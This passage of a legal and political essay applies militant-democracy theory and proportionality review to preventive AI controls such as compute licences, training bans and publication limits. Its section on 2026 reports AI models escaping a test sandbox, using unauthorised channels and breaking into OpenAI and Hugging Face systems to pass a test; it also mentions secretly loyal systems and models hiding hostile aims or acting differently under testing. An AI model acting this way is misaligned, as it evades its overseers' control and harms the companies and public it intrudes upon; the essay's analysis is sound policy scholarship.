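Loewenstein's reasoning fits this danger well. He described fascism as a technique for gaining power, and in 1935 he wrote that modern technique had made even the coup d'état rational. Someone who secretly trains systems to be loyal to one person is doing what the fascist parties did when they built private armies. But a hidden loyalty is harder to prove than the existence of a militia that marches in public, because the evidence is found only in a model's behaviour, its training data or a company's internal messages. Without access to those, a government would have to guess at motives, and Loewenstein's worst mistake, his trust in Konstantin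 Päts, came from believing a government's claim that its opponents were plotting.

Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz borrow the title of Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper's enemies were mainly philosophers, above all Plato, Hegel and Marx, but Pfeffer and colleagues criticise autocrats and the heads of large technology companies. They argue that these people see the separation of powers as an obstacle, and that some of them want to destroy democratic states because such states stand in the way of their plans for immortality and the colonisation of space. Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, that it is naive to discuss a technology without discussing the ideology of the people who make money from it.

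This is close to the way Loewenstein reasoned about movements, and it has the same weakness. The published opinions of a few investors are poor evidence of what a company with thousands of employees is trying to do. A company that lobbies against regulation, even selfishly, is taking part in democratic politics, and Kirshner would protect its right to do so. Pfeffer and colleagues describe the companies much as Loewenstein described the fascists, but they propose economic regulation rather than anything like a party ban. They compare their aim to the way European states used social legislation to restrain early industrial capitalism.

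Under the self-correction argument, a court or parliament would ask whether voters could still remove the person who controlled the AI systems, whatever that person intended. This test applies to presidents as well as chief executives, and it would have applied to Päts. Kirshner's argument applies as soon as a plan threatens other people's participation in politics, but it also limits the response. A state that stopped such a plot would have to aim to restore everyone's participation, and it could not use the plot as an excuse to silence the plotter's political allies.

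### Systems that escape human control

The next danger is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that nobody can stop or correct. Even Pfeffer and colleagues admit that the technical problem of controlling such systems remains unsolved. They also see a paradox in the race to build machines that surpass people in every field and set their own rules, because a company that succeeded would by definition not control what it had built.

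A developer in this position may sincerely support democracy, and would be among the victims. *Can AI Save Democracy?* observes that Loewenstein knew who his own enemies were but did not discuss other hostile groups, such as religious movements that reject democracy. Nothing in his articles suggests that he would have counted a careless engineer as an enemy. Treating the AI system itself as the enemy would not solve the problem, because militant democracy restricts the rights of its enemies, and a machine has no vote, party or freedom of speech for the state to take away. The restriction would fall on the developer. So a government that used Loewenstein's reasoning here would have to treat careless engineers as enemies of democracy, which would be unjust and would give engineers a strong reason to hide their mistakes.

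The self-correction argument fits better. If people could not stop or change a system that ran much of the economy or the government, they would have lost the power to revoke decisions, even if elections continued. Markovitch's addition helps because the argument then no longer requires a hostile aim. But he had political movements in mind, and applying his idea to a laboratory accident extends it considerably.

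Probability matters far more when the argument is extended to AI developers. Abolishing parliament ends democratic self-correction by definition, so Van den Bergh did not need to forecast what would follow if the party he feared carried out its programme. Training a powerful model may or may not end self-correction, so a parliament that wants to stop a training run has to rely on a forecast that may be wrong.

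On the other hand, Kelsen's objection to defying the majority, which made van den Bergh's problem so hard, does not apply when a parliament restrains a company. Nobody voted for the training run, and elected representatives who stop it are exercising majority rule. The company may still have rights against the majority, such as property and freedom of research, but constitutions routinely deal with such conflicts.

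Van den Bergh's account of why democracies can correct themselves also counts in favour of public control of AI. He assumed that the people who decide and the people who bear the consequences are the same. In AI development, a few people decide and everyone bears the consequences. But the same is true of a factory that pollutes a river, so this is a reason for regulation in general, and states accepted it long before there was a theory of militant democracy.

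Kirshner's argument is less useful here. He could describe the harm, since an escaped system could make everyone's political participation worthless. But his principles concern when a state may exclude people from politics, and training a model is not in itself political participation. The principles neither protect that activity nor specify how much risk a state should accept from it.

A restriction can also threaten self-correction. Davidson thinks the world would be very dangerous if China developed superintelligent systems while the West lagged behind, though he would also consider working with China to slow or pause development. If he is right about the danger, a democracy that stopped development on its own might give decisive power to a government that voters can't remove. People who fully accept van den Bergh's argument for protecting self-correction could therefore still disagree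 about whether to pause.

### Careless release

In the remaining case, a developer releases a dangerous capability and other people misuse it. Davidson's example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model trained mainly for software engineering that turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic reportedly held it back from wide release in 2026. A less careful company, or one that had not tested for hacking, might have sold it to everybody.

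The person who misuses such a model may be an enemy of democracy, such as a terrorist, or a thief with no interest in politics. The developer who released it is usually neither. Some developers publish their models because they worry that a few companies will otherwise control AI, a concern Pfeffer and colleagues share. Loewenstein's argument therefore applies to some of the people who misuse a release, but it gives no reason to restrict the release itself.

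Van den Bergh's argument applies only to releases that could destroy a democracy's ability to correct itself, which is different from being irreversible, as the Burum windmill illustrates. A company cannot take back published weights, so every such release is irreversible. But after most kinds of misuse, elections still take place and parliament can still pass a better law. A wave of AI-assisted fraud might cost billions and ruin thousands of people without affecting that ability, whereas an engineered disease that killed a large part of the population might destroy it. The self-correction argument therefore covers only the worst releases, and anyone who relies on it has to show that a particular capability could do that much damage.

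Kirshner's argument applies when misuse keeps people out of politics. If somebody used a released model to send thousands of personal threats to voters or candidates, the state could act against that person, as it could have acted against the men who terrorised Black voters in the American South. Restricting the developer would be harder to justify on this ground, because the developer has not interfered with anyone.

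The theorists did not write about AI in the works described here, so all nine results are inferences from their arguments.

| AI danger | Defence against enemies (Loewenstein) | Protection of self-correction (van den Bergh, Rijpkema) | Protection of participation (Kirshner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or company uses AI to seize power | Applies, if there is proof of the aim | Applies, whatever the motive | Applies once the plan threatens other people's part in politics |
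| An AI system escapes human control | Does not apply, because the developer has no hostile aim | Applies if the loss of control would be general and lasting | Applies weakly, because training a model is not political participation |
| A developer carelessly releases a capability that others misuse | Applies to some misusers, but not to the developer | Applies only if misuse could destroy the power to decide | Applies to misusers who keep others out of politics, but not to the developer |

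The self-correction argument is the only one of the three that covers something in every row without a forced reading, but its breadth is also a reason for suspicion. If a small chance of losing the power to decide were enough, a government could use the argument against almost any risky technology, and perhaps against large public debts. Nitzschner raises the related objection that once a state identifies its existing institutions with the core of democracy, it tends to repress people who want to replace them with different democratic ones. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it treated challenges to its preferred regulator, or to the few companies that regulator has approved, as threats to democracy. The argument stays within reasonable bounds only if the threatened loss is lasting and general, so that the public could not recover its power by any ordinary political means.

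### The precedent of private arms

The laws on private armies, military training and weapons are the closest precedent for preventive AI control among the fourteen kinds of law that Loewenstein surveyed. Most of the others depended on what a group believed or said, whereas a ban on unauthorised military training applies to anyone who drills men without permission. A private body that can use force on a large scale escapes the control of elected government whatever it believes, and even Kelsen accepted that the law must forbid private force.

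A compute threshold works in a similar way. It ignores the developer's opinions, so officials do not have to judge anybody's loyalty, and it is easier to check than a motive. The comparison is strongest when the danger is a seizure of power. The systems Davidson worries about would be more loyal to one person than any party militia, whose members could desert.

A private army has few uses apart from force or the threat of it, while the chips that could train a dangerous model can also be used to model proteins or forecast the weather. A general ban on these chips would therefore prevent much more useful work than a ban on militias. This is a reason to restrict only the largest training runs or particular dangerous uses.

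Arms laws also leave the state's own army in place. That is tolerable because soldiers are citizens who can refuse to fire on a parliament. If Davidson is right, a state that took powerful AI away from companies and used it to replace its own soldiers and officials would remove this protection. The precedent of arms laws justifies disarming companies, but not handing their systems to a president without checks.

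Published model weights are at least as hard to recover as the smuggled arms that made Loewenstein doubt weapons controls. Large data centres are easier to find, because construction and permits take months or years. But hardware controls become less useful as algorithms improve, since developers can then do more with the chips they already own. Davidson thinks outsiders would find algorithmic progress the hardest kind to see.

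### What ordinary safety law already covers

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the doctrine is unnecessary, because safety alone can justify preventive controls. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture for safety. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so prosecutors charged the company with mislabelling, because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it did not. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Nobody had to argue that the manufacturer was an enemy of democracy, or that the poisoning threatened the power to decide.

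The same reasoning applies to other dangerous technologies. A company needs a licence before it builds a nuclear reactor. American laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens, and the FBI screens the people who will have access to them. These laws apply before any harm occurs, and some restrict scientists. Legislators justify them by the danger of the reactor or pathogen itself.

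Nemitz relies on this kind of precedent in his interview with Hendrix. After the Second World War, he says, states adopted laws on the risks of atomic energy before civilian plants began operating. They also created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can send inspectors into countries. He calls this a good experience, although nuclear power later had catastrophic effects and Germany abandoned it. Davidson, by contrast, thinks regulators made an enormous mistake when they stifled the nuclear industry in its infancy. He would begin by making companies disclose how they train their systems, what risks they see and which safety tests they have run. Governments could then refuse to buy from companies that seemed unsafe. Nemitz and Davidson disagree about how strict the rules should be, but neither argument depends on militant democracy.

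The sceptic's argument is weaker for seizures of power. A careless company can cause a nuclear accident, but nobody can use a power station to take over the government, so safety regulators have no experience of looking for conspiracies. Testing a model for hidden loyalties protects the constitution as well as the public's health. Still, ordinary law has other tools for preventing seizures of power. Conspiracy to overthrow the government is a crime in any democracy, competition law limits how much economic power one company may gather, and constitutions divide control of the armed forces. A legislature could require tests for hidden loyalties without declaring any company an enemy.

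Most of the six measures therefore need no special theory.

- Outside audits and incident reports already exist in aviation and medicine.
- A licence above a compute threshold resembles a reactor licence. The threshold serves the same purpose as the quantity limits in laws on explosives and toxic chemicals.
- A pause or ban on training is much more severe, but states do prohibit whole activities because of their risks. Germany legislated to end nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023. A parliament that banned training would need strong evidence of danger, and it could later repeal the ban. If it tried to make the ban impossible to repeal, it would be restricting self-correction in order to protect it.
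- Monitoring of chips and data centres resembles the work of nuclear inspectors, who check that states do not divert material to weapons.

Publishing model weights is a borderline case between expression and action. Some researchers see it as expression, but weights also do things when somebody runs them, whether or not that person understands how they work. A narrow ban on releasing weights that have shown a dangerous capability in tests can be defended on the same grounds as a ban on selling an unsafe drug.

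A ban on publishing research differs because a paper can do harm only if someone reads it and acts on it, so the state restricts the author because of what readers might later do. Existing law allows this in a few narrow cases. The US government treats nuclear weapon design information as secret even if a private person works it out alone. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he published research on how bird flu could spread between mammals. Both rules concern specific technical details with an obvious route to mass death, whereas the publication ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would close a whole field of inquiry. Safety law offers no precedent for a ban this broad, so its supporters would need a justification like Loewenstein's, that a free society must suspend some of its freedom of speech to survive.

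The three arguments give little support to a ban on publishing algorithms. Researchers who publish an algorithm do not usually have a hostile aim, and they do not exclude anyone from politics. The self-correction argument partly counts against the ban, because the public needs published research to discover its own mistakes, including mistakes about how dangerous AI is. That argument could support keeping a specific method secret if the method would let almost anyone build an uncontrollable system, but only until a defence existed. The case for secrecy weakens as the ban covers a broader subject.

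Monitoring people also goes beyond safety law. The FBI screens people who apply to work with listed pathogens, but it does not watch everyone who has studied biology. Police need grounds for suspicion before they investigate someone. The nearest precedent for watching everybody who might build a dangerous system is the political police that Loewenstein wanted. He justified such a force by pointing to organised movements hostile to the constitution, and most AI researchers and programmers belong to no such movement.

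Limits on association and advocacy are not among the six measures, but a government that enforced a strict ban on training might soon want them. It might try to dissolve an open-source group whose members shared forbidden weights, or to silence people who urged others to ignore the ban. If members commit crimes, prosecutors can charge them individually. Dissolving a group for its aims requires the kind of evidence that courts demand before they ban a party, including evidence that the whole group shares those aims. Safety law provides no grounds for restricting people who merely argue. Anybody may campaign to abolish drug testing, and anybody should be free to campaign for the rapid development of superintelligence. Voters who adopt that policy and regret it can elect someone else, as long as the technology has not made that impossible.

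Van den Bergh's argument applies directly to one kind of political campaign about AI. Suppose a party proposed to transfer the government to an AI system permanently, with no election or court that could take the power back. The party might be peaceful, popular and sincere in believing that the system would govern well. A democracy could still refuse to let it succeed, for the same reason that it could refuse a dictator, because voters would be making the one decision they could never revoke. Davidson, by contrast, wants AI systems to advise politicians and negotiate between governments, with human leaders making the final decisions. If voters elected a party that campaigned for this, they could later change their minds.

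## Can a catastrophe that has not happened justify restrictions now?

A government that wants to stop the training of an AI model must act on a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened and may never happen. It could wait until it knows more, but many people who fear advanced AI think waiting is the most dangerous choice.

### The case for acting early

Advocates of restrictions before a catastrophe usually give three reasons: the harm may be irreversible, there may be little time to prevent it, and the catastrophe itself may be the only conclusive proof of the danger. Lawmakers normally write safety laws in response to disasters, as the United States did with drug law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings. This works only if enough people survive the first disaster to prevent a second.

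*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) gives the fullest version of this argument. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck.

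Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that makes a bomb possible. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but physicists would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. He therefore regards censorship, such as a ban on publication, as a stopgap at best.

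The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
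- Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions.

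An invention could devastate civilisation in several ways. It could let individuals kill on a huge scale, as the easy bomb would. It could give powerful states a reason to strike first, or give billions of people a reason to do things that each cause a little damage and together ruin the planet. It could also contain a danger that well-meaning people overlook.

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, though he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research. Changing people's motives would help little, because some weapons would need only one willing user. So he concludes that a general ability to survive black balls requires extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates intensive policing with a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and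 microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. The system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom also argues for preparing before a clear threat appears. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet after decades they had agreed on only limited disarmament. A new danger might leave much less time. If a blogger published an easy method of mass killing tomorrow, governments might have days or hours to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, although he admits that a tyrant could then take it over.

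He presents all this as one consideration among several. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also says that the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. A reader's comment on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that critics often overlook these conditions.

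Bostrom says little about AI in his paper, but one note describes a race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. This is a problem of rivalry, and Bostrom doubts that monitoring citizens would solve rivalry between states and thinks it could even make such conflicts worse. His argument therefore supports an international pause, with inspection of data centres, much better than it supports monitoring individuals. It would support monitoring only if almost anyone could build a devastating system with ordinary equipment. Even then, his case for policing covers only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and most people do not condemn training an AI model.

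Bostrom and the theorists of militant democracy also want to protect different things. He accepts that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose safety on everyone else. Popper and van den Bergh wanted people to keep the ability to remove their rulers, which they would lose under a superpower they could not remove, even if the world survived.

### Expected deaths

Judge Hand's formula from *Dennis* makes the case for early action a calculation by weighing the gravity of a harm, multiplied by its probability, against the harm a restriction does. If the harm is the death of all eight billion people alive and its probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 800,000. At a probability of 1 in a million, the expected number is 8,000, which is still more than in a disaster certain to kill 5,000 people.

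Compared with 8,000 deaths, a licence requirement for a few companies or a ban on training looks like a small burden. The comparison might even seem to justify reading every AI researcher's messages. If the harm includes everyone who would otherwise have been born, the stakes have no obvious limit, and even a tiny probability of catastrophe outweighs any restriction. Pascal's wager has the same structure, since Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly loss.

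Nobody can tell by observation whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, so an official who wants a particular restriction can pick a number that supports it. A government can also multiply a tiny probability by eight billion lives at any time, and so claim the same permanent emergency that Marcuse invoked.

The formula also assumes that the restriction will work. If a pause cut the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, it would save 400,000 expected lives, half the original figure. If the training moved to another country, the pause would save nobody, and if it moved to a less careful developer, the pause would increase expected deaths. Restrictions can also create a small chance of disaster. Anyone who thinks worldwide monitoring has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in permanent dictatorship has to count 800,000 expected victims against it.

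### Why courts ask for facts and for imminence

Germany's Constitutional Court considered a similar argument in 2006. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police had collected personal data from universities and public registers and searched it for young Muslim men who matched a profile of hidden terrorists. A Moroccan student challenged the search, and the court ruled in his favour. The judges accepted that the state may act on a lower probability when the threatened harm is greater. But they held that, however grave the harm, the police must still show with facts that it is sufficiently probable, and that the general threat of terrorism since 2001 did not meet this requirement.

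A requirement that harm be imminent further restrains the state. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1927 that the state has no reason to enforce silence if there is time to answer dangerous speech with more speech. People can also check a forecast about next month sooner than one about the next century, so a government that keeps giving false alarms about imminent harm loses credibility.

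A strict requirement that harm be imminent would rule out early action on AI, because a system might do its worst harm years after the decision that made the harm unavoidable. The European Court of Human Rights avoided this problem in the Refah case by letting Turkey dissolve the party before it could govern alone. A court could treat AI similarly by asking when the last effective chance to act will pass, instead of how soon the harm will occur.

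The government would then need evidence about that moment. When a company plans to publish a model's weights, the irreversible step has a date, and judges can examine the model's behavior in tests. They would have no such evidence for a claim that the state must act this decade because some unknown later system might escape control.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policy should not rely at all on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who restrict the release of open models must therefore be able to justify this to the people who lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor think no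 official can, because nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. No comparable theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters of AI extinction therefore have only their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess.

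A forecaster's good record on other questions does not make their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent and so exaggerates every smaller risk. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95 percent confidence that the other forecaster is better. They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters, which would push the published estimates up.

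The estimates differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records on other subjects spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

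Under Hand's formula, the two medians imply 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths, so either would justify almost any restriction. Neither meets the standard set in the German pharmacy case, which requires a proven or highly probable danger. A forecast that runs to 2100 also would not establish imminence before the European Court of Human Rights.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI of about 1.6 percent, but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is one in a million, and a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The average is about 1 percent, which is far from the true risk in either case. That average is the right number for calculating expected deaths, but a legislature should try to learn which case is real, for example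 through outside audits, before it chooses a severe measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on their essay objected that if forecasts of extinction risk are unreliable, they cannot be confident in that claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in part that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. But a company that trains a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people could reasonably reject the belief that the danger is negligible. A government that leaves the company alone is acting on a low estimate of the danger, even if it never states one.

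The 1938 drug law put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and Congress did not need to calculate the probability of harm first. But Congress had a list of victims and a known poison, and supporters of a ban on AI training have neither.

Experts can also be too confident that something is safe. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, and at most 8, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium would not contribute. If uncertainty always counted in the developer's favour, developers would have a reason not to investigate their own products.

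Another reader points out that even people who trust an estimated probability of extinction cannot tell from it how much a particular law would reduce the risk. Forecasters seem to imagine AI becoming more capable while nobody makes it safer, but companies already work on control and reliability because customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore unclear what would happen without the law, and a court cannot judge whether a restriction helps without some account of that.

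The objection succeeds against severe measures that rest only on a probability of extinction. It is much weaker against measures with other support. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They also call their objection empirical, so better evidence could in principle answer it, though they do not expect such evidence.

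### Accidents as a trigger

A government could wait for an accident that reveals the danger without being fatal, which many writers call a warning shot. Bostrom expects such events to change public opinion drastically. If nuclear bombs were easy to make and had destroyed a few great cities, he thinks, people might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such evidence, people might never be willing to act.

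The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue, more radically, that preventing small accidents may be a mistake, because it keeps the public complacent and makes a ban on dangerous research less likely. On their view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred describe and criticise this argument.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to knowingly make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may be unnecessary. They also doubt that allowing the harm would lead to a ban. If an AI system killed a few people, companies could call it a technical fault that they would fix. If it nearly destroyed humanity, regaining control might be impossible. There might also be no warning, because a system with hostile aims could behave well until it was powerful enough to act on them. Campaigners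 who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility afterward.

These are good reasons not to allow accidents on purpose, but governments can still learn from the accidents that happen anyway, though they may draw conclusions too quickly. The Reichstag fire decree was issued the day after the fire, when few people were in a position to ask whether the fire justified it. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system built in calm times could be less dangerous than one built in a crisis. A parliament could decide in advance which kinds of incident justify which temporary measures, and who must confirm the facts. Such a law would not help if a catastrophe came without warning, so it cannot replace ordinary precautions.

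### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, AI models escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model running with reduced safeguards did most of this. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents without proper safeguards could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

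The models were searching for answers to help them pass the test, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on its investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A legal test that requires a hostile aim is therefore not met here. A prosecutor could not satisfy *Brandenburg*, because nobody urged anyone to break the law. The conditions for banning a party in Germany would not be met either, since OpenAI was not working towards the intrusion.

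German judges apply the requirement of potentiality to parties that have already shown a hostile aim. The requirement looks easier to meet, because success need only be possible, and the incident indicates that AI agents can evade human control. But if possibility were enough without a hostile aim, the state could ban almost any powerful technology.

Ordinary safety law does not require an aim. The intrusion happened, the operator admitted it, and the victim was another company. A court would readily accept that further intrusions were likely enough to justify rules on containment and compulsory incident reports. The case for rules became stronger in September, when OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after another internal model had bypassed safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The intrusion also makes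 a lasting loss of human control over society somewhat more credible, but breaking into computers to pass a test is far from governing a country, and no court could call such a loss highly probable on this evidence.

The incident is better evidence on whether companies can supervise themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out most of the weeks in which the warnings appeared. This is direct evidence for compulsory audits, because it shows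 that a voluntary audit on the company's terms, though less restrictive, may miss important events.

Developers have also published their own assessments of the danger. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those in the July incident. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in June 2026 for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He named biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" as near-term concerns.

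Judges tend to take a company seriously when it says that its own product is dangerous, since the admission can drive away customers and invite regulation. These statements would help a government show that its forecast was reasonable, which is the standard at the middle level of review that the German Constitutional Court described in 1979. They would not establish that a catastrophe is imminent. Outsiders can at least check OpenAI's prediction about other models before long, unlike a forecast for 2100.

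By September the industry's leaders were asking for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slowing down within nine hours on one Saturday. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

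These calls are weaker evidence than the incident, because they show what well-informed people fear but don't measure the danger, and the companies have interests of their own. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raised the question of whether the September statements were a safety measure or a strategic retreat. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after raising 81.3 billion dollars on the stock market, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so it could probably afford to wait more easily than a smaller rival. However, both companies acknowledge that they lose ground to competitors by slowing down, and Anthropic is moving more than a hundred employees to safety and related work.

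A government defending a compulsory pause in court would have to explain why voluntary ones are not enough. It could cite Amodei's argument that only a law can make every company comply. He also wants a regulator that can ban the release of models that prove too dangerous. But he writes that the risks depend heavily on what developers choose to do, and that the right choices can make them "very small". A company fighting a total ban on training could quote that sentence to argue that a milder measure would work.

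## Which limits on AI would pass proportionality and judicial review?

Courts review preventive AI controls one measure at a time, when someone challenges them, and ask which right the measure restricts, what danger it addresses and what the state could have done instead. American courts do not use the four steps of proportionality (legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance), but they ask many of the same questions under their rules on speech and fair procedure. The most useful precedents concern terrorism and computer code, because in those cases too the state restricted people based on a forecast of harm.

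### Deference on the danger, scrutiny of the means

Judges rarely reject a government's forecast of danger, but they are more willing to reject its response. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, did so in the Belmarsh case of December 2004. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament had let the home secretary detain foreign nationals without trial if he suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. Nine men, some of them held at Belmarsh prison in London, challenged this power.

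Eight of the nine judges accepted, some of them with doubts, that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, thought such a prediction was largely a political judgement. Seven of those eight still found the detention law incompatible with human rights. British citizens who posed the same threat remained free, and the foreign suspects could leave whenever another country would take them. One went to France. Bingham found it hard to see why a government that thought a man so dangerous would let him continue his activities from there.

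Both objections could apply to AI. A restriction might cover one company while its rivals sold equally dangerous models, or a developer might lawfully move the same training run abroad. Even if a government persuaded a court that advanced AI is a grave danger, it could still lose on either objection.

The men won their case, but the detentions continued because British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament. In March 2005, Parliament replaced the detentions with control orders, which could impose curfews and electronic tags and also applied to British citizens.

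### A licence above a compute threshold

A hypothetical law forbids anyone to start a training run above 10^26 operations without a licence. The regulator must grant the licence if the developer shows that it can protect the model from theft, contain it during training and testing, and shut it down.

Such a law mainly restricts the freedom to run a business. A university that wanted to train a model of this size could also invoke freedom of research, which Germany's Basic Law protects without expressly allowing parliament to limit it. A German court would therefore let the state restrict research only to protect another constitutional value, such as human life. An American court would probably treat the licence as economic regulation and review it leniently, unless the developer convinced the court that training a model is speech.

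Preventing mass harm is a legitimate aim, but a challenger might call it a pretext, since a licensing requirement can protect established companies from new rivals, as Bavaria's pharmacy law did. Judges could test that claim by checking whether the licence conditions fit a safety purpose. Rules on containment do, while a cap on the number of licences would not.

Suitability is less certain, because computation is only a rough guide to danger. As algorithms improve, a fixed computation threshold misses a larger number of dangerous models every year. It may also catch a large training run that produces something harmless. But a restriction only has to help to some extent, and a threshold that the regulator can revise should pass.

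The main dispute would be over necessity, meaning whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. A challenger would propose requiring developers to notify the authorities, submit to audits and pass tests before release, but not to get permission to train. The government's best reply is the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which an internal research model did most of the damage. Tests before release come too late if a model escapes while its developers are still testing it. The challenger could then suggest inspecting the developer's containment before training begins, but if training may not start until the developer passes, the inspection amounts to a licence requirement.

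A court would want incident records that show whether accidents cluster above the threshold. It would also want evidence that officials can judge containment before the model exists, and figures for how long a decision takes and what losses the delay causes.

On balance, the 1958 pharmacy judgment supports the government's case. The German judges were much more tolerant of conditions an applicant can meet by his own efforts, such as professional training, than of conditions outside his control, such as whether the town needs another pharmacy. A safety licence is the first kind of condition, provided that a careful developer can obtain it. If the regulator could delay for years or refuse without reasons, the licence would work as a ban, and judges should review it as one.

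### A ban on training beyond a set capability

Suppose the law bans training any system that can, for example, carry out AI research without human help. No applicant could qualify for permission. The ban would restrict both business and research, and it would stop universities and companies from finding out whether such a system could be safe.

Criminal law also requires that people can foresee what the state will punish. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, often after training, so a company could cross the line without knowing it. A challenger would therefore propose a milder rule under which developers stop at fixed points during training, run agreed tests, and go no further if the results exceed a limit. To defeat this proposal, the government would have to show that the tests miss dangerous abilities, perhaps because models behave differently when tested, or that a model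 can do harm between two checkpoints.

Suitability is a harder question for the ban than for the licence. If the training moves abroad, the ban has the same defect as a detention law that lets its suspects go to France. Judges would want an agreement with the main rival states, or at least hardware controls that make relocation difficult.
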